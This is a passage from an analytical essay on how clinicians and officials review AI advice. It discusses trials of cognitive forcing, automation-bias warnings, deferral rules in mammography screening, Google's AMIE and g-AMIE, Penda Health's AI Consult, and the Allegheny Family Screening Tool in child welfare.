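Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The simplest version makes the doctor record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes supporting research in which physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

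Deferring less does not necessarily produce better decisions. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to answer before or after seeing the AI's analysis. Overall scores did not differ significantly (82% for those who answered first, 85% for those who saw the AI's analysis first). But the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. This may be because judging first helps a doctor resist the AI's errors, which raises d in the formula, but also gives her an answer to defend against correct advice, which raises o. Deferring more helped on these cases because the AI was considerably better than the physicians, but it would have done harm with the sepsis model.

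Physicians who followed the instructions to answer first also spent 92 seconds more per case than those who saw the AI first, which would add about half an hour to a day with 20 such cases. After physicians who had answered first saw the AI's view, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The physician's answer apparently influenced the AI, so a physician who took its agreement as independent confirmation would have been too confident. An easy technical solution is to have the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's.

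Another approach is to show the evidence for and against each option instead of a single recommendation. Everett's system did this with a table that listed each diagnosis, whether the physician or the AI had proposed it, and the findings that supported or contradicted it. Physicians gained 7 to 10 points over conventional resources, whereas those in Goh's 2024 trial gained 2 with an ordinary chatbot on the same cases. The table may have contributed, but the instructions, the physicians and perhaps the underlying model also differed, and neither trial tested the table alone. Research on explanations more broadly is inconsistent. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect on team performance, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations.

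One might expect physicians to think more independently if the AI leaves the choice open. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning physicians to one of three kinds of advice. These are the percentages of optimal decisions:

| Advice shown | Physicians' decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3 | 31.8 |
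| Two or three options to consider | 47.9 | 31.2 |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9 | 43.2 |

The single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from no advice. Some physicians were frustrated by getting several conflicting options with similar confidence, and many of those told what to avoid said they would prefer to know what to do. A few wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with made them look at the patient again. One said it felt as though someone was watching and judging the decision. A plain recommendation may therefore provoke more thought than a balanced list, at least among specialists who already have their own view.

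Deliberate friction, such as a warning or a delay before a doctor can accept advice, could target the cases that most need attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different developers produced the ratings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

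This is a useful improvement for a small addition to the screen. But the traffic light both slows the doctor down and shows her the assessments of three other models, so the benefit may come from the extra opinions instead of from more careful thought. The researchers inserted the trial's errors themselves, and other models could probably detect them. But models trained on similar text may share the errors they make naturally, and a green light on wrong advice could make a doctor less likely to question it, as a citation that seems to support it can. Errors would also be far rarer in a clinic than in the trial, where they appeared in half the recommendations. If most red lights turned out to be false alarms, doctors would soon learn to ignore them.

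No design tested so far is best for every task. Having doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's makes most sense where they are at least as accurate as the AI, or where an error would be serious enough to justify the extra time. Where the AI is clearly better, it may be more useful to direct reviewers to the few cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

### Choices without a right answer

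All these calculations depend on someone deciding which answers count as errors. In the sepsis experiment, a panel of five experts rated the treatments, and physicians working without AI chose, between them, an average of almost eight different treatments per case. If so many specialists disagree with the panel, some of their "errors" may be defensible decisions. Still, everyone wanted the patient to survive, so better evidence could in principle show who was right.

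Better evidence would not settle Marcus's case. Suppose an AI system recommends surveillance because it suits most men with his tumour, but his urologist recommends surgery after hearing that he can't sleep. An evaluator who treated the AI's recommendation as correct would record a wrong override, and would give a perfect score to a urologist who approved surveillance without asking Marcus anything. In such cases, o measures how often doctors depart from a standard, even though some of those departures are what patients need.

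Defining the right answer as whatever a well-informed Marcus would choose may not fix the formula, though it would give his urologist credit for finding out about his worry. Patients often work out their preferences while discussing the options, so there may be no settled answer beforehand to score her or the AI against.

The urologist contributes partly by providing information. Marcus's dread of waiting changes the question the AI has to answer, and she would miss it if she only checked the AI's output against his medical record. But someone else could ask him how he feels about waiting, so this does not by itself show that a doctor must approve the result.

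Accuracy cannot replace consent. Even if a system could predict with certainty that Tomás would choose surveillance, he would not have agreed to it until someone had explained the options and he had said yes. The AMA's recent framework, as Southwick reports, makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "circumstances, preferences, and goals". The need for consent is a stronger reason to keep a person involved than the claim that doctors will catch the AI's mistakes, and it would still apply if Emanuel's predictions about accuracy came true.

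Human review should not let doctors override the AI's advice however they like. A surgeon who changes a recommendation from surveillance to surgery because she prefers operating has imposed her own values on the patient, and calling the decision discretionary would hide this. A hospital could ask doctors who depart from the AI's advice to record whether they did so because of a medical fact or because of something the patient said. It could then judge whether the departures based on medical facts were right, where later results allow, and ask patients whether the other departures reflected what they wanted.

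Separating the two would also show where review is worth the time. If a tool is more accurate than Marcus's urologist at estimating the chance that his cancer will spread, she will probably make the estimate worse by adjusting it. She would do better to accept the estimate and ask him what he thinks of it.

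## Dividing clinical work between AI and clinician

If Marcus's urologist accepts a tool's estimate and spends her time asking him what he thinks of it, she and the tool are doing different jobs. Clinics can also have an AI system decide some cases and leave the rest to a clinician, handle one stage of every consultation, or look for mistakes while the clinician does the whole consultation. Researchers have tried versions of all three with real patients, two of them in large randomised trials.

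### Deciding which cases need a clinician

Deferral means that a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. The usual rule compares expected losses. To get an expected loss, one multiplies the chance of each possible error by how bad that error would be and adds up the results. The system should defer when:

AI's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of the clinician's time

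Take breast screening, in which a radiologist looks at a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Suppose an unnecessary recall counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 100. The radiologist misses 20% of cancers, recalls 3% of healthy women, and spends time worth 0.05 on each mammogram. (The numbers are illustrative.) If an AI model puts the chance of cancer at p, the expected losses are:

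AI, no recall: 100 × p

AI, recall: 1 − p

radiologist: 100 × 0.2 × p + 0.03 × (1 − p)

The AI would choose whichever of its two options has the smaller loss. For three women with different estimates, the rule works out like this:

| Model's estimate of cancer | AI's better option | AI's expected loss | Radiologist's expected loss plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | No recall | 0.01 | 0.08 | AI |
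| 1% | Recall | 0.99 | 0.28 | Radiologist |
| 60% | Recall | 0.40 | 12.06 | AI |

The woman at 0.01% almost certainly has no cancer, so a radiologist would mostly add a small risk of a needless recall. The woman at 60% clearly needs more tests, and a radiologist might wrongly send her home. At 1%, the AI's two options are about equally bad, so a second kind of expertise is worth paying for. With these numbers, the radiologist would read mammograms with estimates between about 0.1% and 4.4%. If her time cost ten times as much, she would read only those between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

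The example assumes that she misses the same share of cancers whatever the model's estimate. In practice she would rarely miss an obvious tumour, so developers need to measure her accuracy separately at each level of the model's score. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system, CoDoC, that did this. CoDoC used the model's score, the clinician's decision and the patient's actual condition in each past case to learn at which scores to rely on the clinician. On UK breast screening records, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. However, these results were calculated from old records, and CoDoC was not used in the women's care.

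A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more cautious arrangement, in which a radiologist still read every screening mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each one in Sweden. In the AI group, a model's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and only those with the highest scores went to two. One radiologist read the rest, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which the paper defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening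 noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Screening with AI caught just over 80% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result in both groups. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

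This is the best evidence for dividing work by case, although some reports exaggerate it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. But with about 53,000 women in each group, the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, and it did.

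ICT&Health reports a 29% increase in cancers found at screening. That is about 76 more women, while only about 11 fewer had a cancer diagnosed afterwards. The next round of screening would probably have found some of the other cancers. Some may have been slow tumours like Marcus's, which might never have caused harm, and treating those women would be a drawback of better detection. Results from later rounds should show how many such tumours there were.

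### Decisions with no answer to learn from

CoDoC could learn when to defer because a biopsy or later scan showed whether a woman had cancer. Marcus's choice between surgery and surveillance has no such correct answer to learn from.

A developer could instead use earlier patients' choices as the correct answers. Suppose 97 in 100 men with such a tumour chose surveillance, and a plan that doesn't match the man's choice counts as a loss of 1. A model trained on these choices could recommend surveillance to everyone with an expected loss of 0.03. If a urologist's time counted as a loss of 0.05, the rule would never send anyone to her, and Marcus would be one of the 3 in 100 men with a plan they didn't want.

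Another possible training measure is whether patients regret their decision a year later, but this seems too blunt. Each patient has lived with only one of the options and may come to accept it. The Cochrane review also found that decision aids improved people's choices without changing regret.

A separate problem is that a model's confidence in a diagnosis doesn't settle how to treat the patient. A model might correctly classify Marcus's tumour as slow-growing with 99% confidence, which would make his case a good candidate for automation under the rule for mammograms. He would still face a difficult choice between incontinence and years of worry, and the stakes for him would be as high as if the model's confidence were low.

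Systems could instead defer to clinicians when doctors disagree, since disagreement often means more than one option is defensible. Chandak's dilemmas often divided physicians, and a model trained on such data could learn to recognise some of these cases. It would miss cases where doctors agree out of habit, and it would waste time on cases where they disagree because some of them are wrong.

Deferring by type of decision is simpler. A clinic could require that the patient and a clinician make every choice between surgery and surveillance, whatever the model's score. This takes more of clinicians' time, but they would need to talk with each man anyway to get his consent. The clinic would have to list such decisions in advance and would probably overlook a few.

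### Letting AI take the history

When the work is divided by stage, every patient gets both an AI system and a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. After the interview, a physician reviews g-AMIE's work and decides what to tell the patient. This is asynchronous oversight, in which a clinician must review and authorise an AI system's work before any advice reaches the patient, but can do so whenever she has time instead of following the conversation live.

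The interview has three phases. g-AMIE first asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and the patient's medical and family history, and updates a summary before each new question. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart. In the last phase, it summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, invites questions and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

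A separate guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a personal recommendation, the agent makes up to three attempts to rewrite it. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because worried patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. In one simulated consultation, a patient asked whether they could have something serious like cancer. g-AMIE replied that the worry was natural but that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

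After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a SOAP note, a format doctors already use. The note covers what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and what to do next (plan). g-AMIE writes the sections in that order so that its diagnosis builds on a summary of the facts, and then drafts a message to the patient.

The physician sees all this on a review screen that the researchers designed with 10 outpatient physicians. In hour-long interviews, the physicians described how they make decisions and sketched an ideal screen. They wanted to edit the note and see the original conversation, so the screen shows the transcript on the left, the editable note in the middle and the message on the right. The reviewing physician can send the message, with or without changes, or request a follow-up consultation.

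Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant as the interviewer. (The last two professions treat patients in the US, often under a physician's oversight.) Everyone had to withhold individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview. The figures are percentages of scenarios:

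| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer withheld individual advice | 90.0 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
| Correct diagnosis came first | 81.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 |
| Reviewer's edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |

g-AMIE's few lapses were mild. One evaluator judged each consultation, and found none in which g-AMIE had definitely given advice, compared with 15% for the physicians and 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But the boundary is vague. When three people had earlier labelled similar conversations for medical advice, they reached only 80% agreement.

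The fairer reading of the table is that the study's task suits an AI system better than it suits a doctor, which is a reasonable thing to want when dividing work between them. It doesn't show that AI interviews patients better than doctors do. Physicians usually form a diagnosis as they ask questions and then share it, but the study made them work by text, without training, and stop halfway through that process. Vedadi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about how these professions perform in practice.

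The effect of the reviewers' edits on diagnostic quality is more troubling. Of the 60 scenarios, the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4, worsened them in 13 and did neither in 43. The review formula predicts this pattern when the system is more accurate than its reviewer. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, because diagnoses that start with a high score have more room to fall than to rise.

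Besides working on the diagnosis, the reviewers added advice to seek urgent care, corrected details that the AI had made up, improved its follow-up plans, and shortened its long notes. But independent evaluators thought that the reviewers had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios. A reviewer's approval therefore shows that a physician takes responsibility for the message, but it is weak evidence that the message is right.

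Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and the saving over an ordinary visit may be much smaller because typing is probably slower than talking. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Several reviewers found the work tiring, and some wanted to contact the patient directly, which the screen did not allow.

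### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different split with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment for a new problem. AMIE took the history and, unlike g-AMIE, told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to raise at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary, saw the patient and decided on treatment. AMIE also produced treatment plans, which the researchers kept for later comparison and did not show to patients or clinicians.

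A supervising physician watched every conversation live by video call and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, became very distressed or asked to stop. No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Supervisors spoke to patients three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming.

No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The patients most likely to cause a stop were also kept out, because staff had directed emergencies elsewhere and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Even so, one patient turned out during the chat to want help with a pregnancy-related problem and another with a mental health problem, although the clinic had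 recorded other reasons for their visits. A clinic that uses the stated complaint to decide who may talk to an AI system should expect such cases regularly.

Eight weeks later, physicians checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate their plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AMIE because only the clinicians could examine patients and read their records, and many had also read AMIE's transcript.

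Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose during the conversation whether or not they were right, and that higher confidence did not go with better accuracy. Deferral depends on a model's estimates reflecting how likely it is to be right, as they do for mammograms, so AMIE could not safely use its own confidence to decide which patients need a doctor.

The study used more physician time than usual care because a supervisor watched each chat. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved treatment. Of the 44 survey responses from clinicians who had read AMIE's material, 75% called it helpful. Several clinicians said in interviews that they could check a patient's story instead of collecting it, which left more time for advice. In another 16 responses, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the material, so those patients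 presumably had to repeat what they had already told AMIE.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both AMIE studies and employs many of the researchers. Because Alphabet has an interest in showing that its product is safe, an independent team should repeat the clinic study, preferably with less strictly selected patients.

### AI Consult as a safety net

AI Consult leaves the whole consultation to a clinician and warns her when something looks wrong. The tool belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training treat most patients. Whenever an officer moves on from a section of the electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks what she has written. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until she acknowledges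 it. She can then change her decision or keep it.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. In one early design, the check ran only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and it was awkward to change it, so Penda moved the check earlier. When officers had to request advice, the tool covered only about 60% of visits. Penda also had to reduce the number of red alerts about gaps in the history, because officers start to ignore alerts when there are too many. These changes are good examples of human-centred design, because testing the model alone could not have revealed the problems.

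*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer history-taking errors.

Having the tool was not enough to change much in the first month. Treatment errors were only about 4% lower, which could be chance, and officers with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as officers without it would have. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach the others and told each officer how they ranked. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

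The next test was the randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against Emanuel, run at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a serious mistake such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

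After accounting for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results may differ partly because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the others attended the Zimmerman clinic. If failures were more common there, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. But the confidence interval includes an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, so the trial does not show that AI Consult prevented treatment failures.

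### How better decisions can leave outcomes unchanged

Korom and colleagues counted errors in records, while Agweyu and colleagues counted patients who fared badly. Agweyu and colleagues also had experts rate 2,000 records, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as great with the tool. Their trial therefore largely repeated the earlier finding and also tested whether the improvement made a difference to patients.

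Most of the errors evidently did little harm within two weeks. Korom and colleagues report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. If that was a 12.7% reduction, about 57 in 100 visits without the tool contained a treatment error, yet only about 2 in 100 patients in the trial had a treatment failure. An officer might, for instance, have forgotten to tell a patient when to come back, or prescribed a drug they didn't need. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses get better with little or no treatment.

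Suppose, optimistically, that failures fell in the same proportion as treatment errors. The rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.74%. The usual formula for the size of trial needed to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

With p1 = 0.020 and p2 = 0.0174, this gives about 42,600 patients per group. The trial's planners multiplied their own figure by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Doing the same here would bring the total to about 128,000 patients. The planners needed only about 9,000 because they wanted to detect a much larger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is still possible.

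Officers also often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and considered about 92% of the alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought their response unjustified in 71.6%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. It also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool came to trigger fewer red alerts.

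Fuller notes, rather than better care, may explain part of the earlier result. AI Consult flags gaps in the record, and the raters judged care from the same record, so an officer who responds to an alert by writing a fuller note may get a better rating even if the patient gets the same treatment. In the trial, the tool made no clear difference to antibiotic prescribing for fever or to the treatment of high blood pressure. The raters in the earlier study also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded that study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters.

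The most plausible reading is that AI Consult improves some decisions and many notes but has a small effect on patients' health, so a 16% reduction in diagnostic errors would not reduce the number of sick patients by the same proportion. The tool could still be worth using, because the model cost about four US cents per patient and the trial found no sign that it caused harm.

### Who handles fear, unusual facts and trade-offs

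All these designs deal mainly with diagnosis and treatment. They leave the other parts of the judgement to different people:

| Design | Frightened patient | Unusual case | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Clinic staff | One radiologist, or two if the AI's score is high | Whoever sets the threshold for recall |
| g-AMIE | AI, then a physician's message | AI has to ask about it, and a physician can request a follow-up | Physician, often without speaking to the patient |
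| AMIE in the clinic | AI, then the clinician at the visit | Clinician at the visit | Clinician and patient at the visit |
| AI Consult | Clinician | Clinician, with alerts | Clinician and patient |

The actors preferred g-AMIE to the human interviewers on every measure of communication, including empathy. But the actor who asked about cancer got sympathy without an answer, and a real patient would have had to wait for a written message. Chida's supervisor could respond to his patient's fear as soon as he noticed it. A clinic that used g-AMIE could reduce the harm by having the system alert a nurse to such questions, who could phone the patient the same day.

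The real patients in Boston rated AMIE less favourably than the actors did. Physicians who read the conversations rated its empathy more highly than the patients did, and fewer than half of the patients felt sure that it was honest or would keep their information private. They did, however, see a clinician within days. Patients never see AI Consult, by contrast, and those in the trial were equally satisfied with and without it.

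When a patient is unusual, the important fact has to reach someone who understands it. g-AMIE may be better at drawing out that fact than a hurried clinician. It asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, while the two groups of human interviewers asked about 40.0% and 51.7%. Its questions would probably have brought out Tomás's heart failure. But the reviewing physician sees only what was typed, so she would miss a lowered gaze, and she might not notice from a long, fluent note that g-AMIE had failed to ask a question.

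AI Consult has the opposite weakness, because the officer can look at the patient but the tool receives only what she types. If she has decided too early that a feverish child has malaria, she may not record the stiff neck that would have set off an alert. In MASAI, only one radiologist would review an unusual-looking cancer with a low score, instead of the two who would have reviewed it before. This might matter if the model's training data included nothing like it.

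g-AMIE is weakest at handling the trade-off. Its reviewer can send a plan or request a follow-up, and a busy physician will be tempted to send the plan. This hardly matters for a blood test, but Marcus would receive a recommendation about his prostate from someone who had never discussed the options with him, even if g-AMIE had accurately recorded his dread of waiting. A clinic could make follow-up the default for decisions like his and require physicians to give a reason for sending a plan instead.

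The Boston arrangement handles trade-offs better because AMIE left treatment decisions for the visit. Some clinicians thought that patients who had already organised their story participated more in the decision, though nobody measured this.

With AI Consult, the officer and patient can still weigh the options together, but Penda's rankings could interfere. If a mother declines a hospital referral because she has no one to watch her other children, the officer may respect her decision and look for a second-best plan. The red alert might then stay on, and the visit would count against the officer just as a careless mistake would. Penda could avoid this by letting officers record that the patient declined and leaving those visits out of the ranking. A supervisor would need to review some of these visits, since officers could easily record a refusal just to dismiss an alert.

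## Discretion in child protection, bail and public benefits

Officials who investigate families, set bail or pay benefits make discretionary judgements much as doctors do, but they act with the power of the state. A mother in Nairobi can decline a hospital referral for her child, but a mother in Pittsburgh cannot decline an investigation if a teacher reports her for neglect. Many of these officials have worked with risk scores for years, so researchers have been able to study large numbers of real decisions.

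### Why officials have discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the teachers, police officers and social workers who deal directly with the public make policy in practice, because they decide how general rules apply to particular people, usually with too little time. Legislators cannot foresee every case. A law can require an investigation whenever someone alleges sexual abuse, but no law could list every reason why a child might come to school hungry three days in a row.

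The state also owes the person affected a hearing and reasons for its decision. If a school suspects a father of neglect, he may be able to explain that he has just lost his job and is waiting for benefits. Listening to him would be pointless if a rule had already fixed the outcome, and he needs the official's reasons to challenge the decision.

Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research from Michigan which found that calls to child protection services about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home.

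Like Marcus's urologist, a child protection worker has incomplete information, weighs goods that people rank differently, and may have to talk with someone who is frightened. But the urologist is trying to help Marcus, who can refuse surgery. A child protection worker may have to act against a parent's wishes for the child's sake, and a judge has to weigh a defendant's liberty against the safety of strangers. Asking Marcus what he wants goes a long way towards settling his case, but asking the parent or the defendant settles much less. Officials also learn less about the results of their decisions. A urologist can follow both the men she treats and the men she monitors, whereas a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come back to court if released.

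### From a call to an investigation in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a predictive tool for child welfare called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

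In the process Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, someone, such as a teacher, reports a concern, and state staff classify the report. The county must investigate every report that alleges abuse as defined by state law, so the AFST affects only the other reports, most of which concern neglect. For these, a county screener reads the allegation and looks up the family in a database that links earlier child protection cases, arrests and other public records. She then runs the AFST, which turns the records into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).

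The first version used two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again, and the other the chance that the child would enter foster care. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it later dropped the first model, because a high score did not necessarily point to serious abuse or neglect.

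The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Investigation is the default for the highest scores. In the first version, these were foster care scores of 18 or more, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. If the county investigates, a different worker visits the family and decides with a supervisor whether to offer services or, in severe cases, to ask a court to remove the child. Before the AFST, screeners did not find out what happened to the families, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

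Officials and courts decide whether to remove a child from home, so a model trained to predict removal learns some of their habits as well as the danger to the child. The sepsis model similarly learns doctors' habits in ordering tests.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the AFST sometimes showed screeners the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with screeners' decisions to see how screeners responded to bad advice.

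The screeners clearly paid attention to the tool. The county still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but among those whose correct score should have triggered the default, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. The screeners also noticed many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited, investigators accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15% of the second, which suggests that the screeners had recognised real problems.

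They were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases in which the tool wrongly triggered the default, compared with 66% of all the cases in which it triggered the default. An inflated score can therefore put a family through an investigation for no good reason. Below the highest scores, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated.

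The screeners had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had the caller's account, could look up the correct records in the database, and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the tool was introduced will do as well, which is similar to the worry that endoscopists will lose their skills.

### Whether the tool or the workers reduced the racial gap

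More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every family with a high score. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in their *Extended Analysis*, repeated the work. These are the percentages of children whose cases went to investigation when screeners had a choice:

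| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the AFST | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Workers with the AFST | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| AFST alone (hypothetical) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

The workers' gap was much smaller than the tool's would have been. The cut-off probably explains only part of this difference. Under the hypothetical rule, the county would have investigated 58% of all children, more than it actually did. If it had investigated only the families whose scores triggered the default, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the workers' gap. The workers' gap hardly changed when the AFST was introduced, so the workers mostly prevented a disparity the tool would have created and did little to reduce the one that already existed.

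One of the researchers gives an example of this on the blog of GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota. A worker looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse, and thought a prison sentence from ten years earlier was no longer relevant.

In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been more accurate than the workers who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, it was slightly less accurate, by 48.4% to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is more accurate. They add that workers have a different goal from the one the tool was built for, so it is somewhat unfair to judge workers by how well they predict the outcomes the tool is meant to predict.

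Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the AFST to work without people. They compared decisions before and after the tool's launch, using data from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and the AFST reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, for which investigation is the default.

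Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the AFST, so an independent team should repeat this analysis. But the two groups' findings are compatible, because workers with the tool may well treat Black and white families more equally than workers without it, and more equally than the tool would alone.

### Two randomised trials in child protection

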